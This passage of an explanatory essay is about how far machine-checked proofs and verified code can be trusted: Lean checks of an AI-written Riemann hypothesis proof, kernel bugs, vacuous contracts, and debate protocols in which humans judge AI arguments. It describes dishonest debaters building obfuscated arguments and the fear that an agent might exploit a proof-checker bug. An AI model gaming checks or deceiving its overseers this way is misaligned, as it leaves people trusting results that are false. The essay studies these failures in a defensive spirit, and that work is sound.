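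Experts had already vetted the two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland (2026) logged further checks on the proof's 175,187 modules in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered a definition, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The program con-leche checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

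Checking the statement can be much harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to judge such proofs, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but it has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy would be more dangerous, because an AI could prove it.

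OpenAI published 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily assume it did. In another AI-written proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, the sporadic groups.

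The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The file exploited a missing check in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A slightly out-of-date version of a second, independently written checker also accepted the file because of a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Using several up-to-date checkers, as people did for the Riemann proof, makes accepting a false proof much less likely.

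### What the contracts leave out

Software rarely has a specification as short and settled as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The shop might require that, after an import, every product in the supplier's file has the price given there. A program that also set all other prices to zero would meet this requirement, so a proof checker would accept it. Someone who knows the shop has to notice that the specification should also protect the other prices.

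A contract can even be empty. If a function requires a price both above and below zero, no input meets the requirement, so any code satisfies the contract. Verification languages also let programmers accept some claims without proof. Dafny, for example, has markers that add an unproved assumption or switch off verification for part of a program. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on failures in AI-written verified code, cites these markers. A reviewer of such code should search for them before trusting the checker's result.

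Other requirements apply to the whole program. If a page calls ten units in turn and each takes up to 0.2 seconds, the page can take two seconds. Limiting each unit to 0.1 seconds would reduce that to one second, but memory is harder to divide because the total depends on which units run at the same time. If five exporters each need 300 megabytes, any one of them would run on a machine with one gigabyte, but running all five at once would crash it.

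Security can fail in a similar way. One unit might record failed requests in full to help with debugging, while another puts the customer's password in the login request. Both units can meet their contracts, and the shop still ends up with passwords in a file that all its staff can read. Preventing this requires a program-wide rule about where passwords may go.

A verified function may still be too slow to use. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that writes verified Dafny programs, translates them into Python and runs them under time limits. Its developers had to add Python code so that fewer verified programs would exceed the limits.

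Unit-by-unit review also assumes honest mistakes, and it is weaker against deliberate harm spread over several units.

### A wrong argument with no fault anyone can find

Often nobody has a complete proof, and a person must judge an argument instead. One proposal is *debate*, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a large pull request. One AI writes the change, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the calculation, and the second disputes a single step, which calls an outside library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the program uses, and the person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

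Debate needs this narrowing because a full explanation can be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even a calculation that is short for an AI can be infeasible to write out in steps a person can judge.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the faulty step. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

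Their simplest example uses a number made by multiplying two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. At most two of these assertions are false. A judge who checked 100 ranges at random would have about a 0.02% chance of finding a false assertion, and the honest debater can't point to one without factoring the number.

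Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard. They worried more about the physics questions in their trials because, as far as they could tell, a debater could build a wrong argument for every one of them that looked just like an honest argument. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims before they were half written out, and a single error could undermine the whole argument.

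They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a fault, or robust enough to survive many faults. They thought this might be an important limit on amplification as well as debate. This limit doesn't affect the Riemann proof, because a computer can check every step. But it could well affect an argument that a million-line program never reveals a password, because that argument may contain thousands of claims that need human judgement.

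### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules for the debate. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one. The prover scores points for identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities.

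Suppose the prover makes 100 subclaims, and both sides can tell that exactly one is false but not which one. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and still maintain that the overall claim is false. A subclaim the prover picks at random will probably be true, so the estimator's figure for it is off by only 0.01 and the prover gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power. For an honest prover to win, the AI must be able to answer all the subclaims correctly, and the argument must be *stable*: if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. For instance, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has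 ρ = 4.

Software is often much less stable. If a program needs all 20 of its units and exactly one is faulty, each unit has only a 5% chance of being faulty, but the program is certain to fail, so ρ = 20. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/160,000 when ρ = 20, so the reward for honesty nearly disappears. The estimator's work also grows roughly as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so each level can have only a few.

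The rules reject an honest argument that isn't stable enough, which is safe but can mean rejecting good code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could make the argument for a pull request more stable with many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. The guarantees are mathematical and apply to idealised debaters with a judge who answers the last question correctly. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

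### How much software comes with proofs?

Nobody seems to have counted how much ordinary software AI has helped to verify. Research still relies heavily on set exercises. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that surveys the benchmarks, uses one with standardised tasks in three languages and another, Dalek Bench, in which an AI completes or repairs proofs in an existing repository. *Vero* (2026) examines whether agents can build whole verified repositories, which is harder. *AxDafny* says developers could verify routine library functions and data-processing code if the tools become easier to use. This suggests that verifying everyday code with AI is still unusual.

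The best-documented example is con-leche, the fast checker from the Riemann proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that Claude wrote both the checker and a proof of its consistency, while the programmer Joachim Breitner supervised closely. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would make the checker accept a contradiction, assuming the set theory it relies on is consistent. It doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions to let a false proof through.

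Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this seemed worth the effort because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this unless it was told to.

A proof checker suits formal verification unusually well because its main requirement is exact and logicians have studied it for decades. Much of the shop's import has no requirement like that, and a proof can't show whether the admin page is clear. But a team could write exact contracts for converting pounds to pence, saving either all the prices or none, and keeping the cache consistent with the database.
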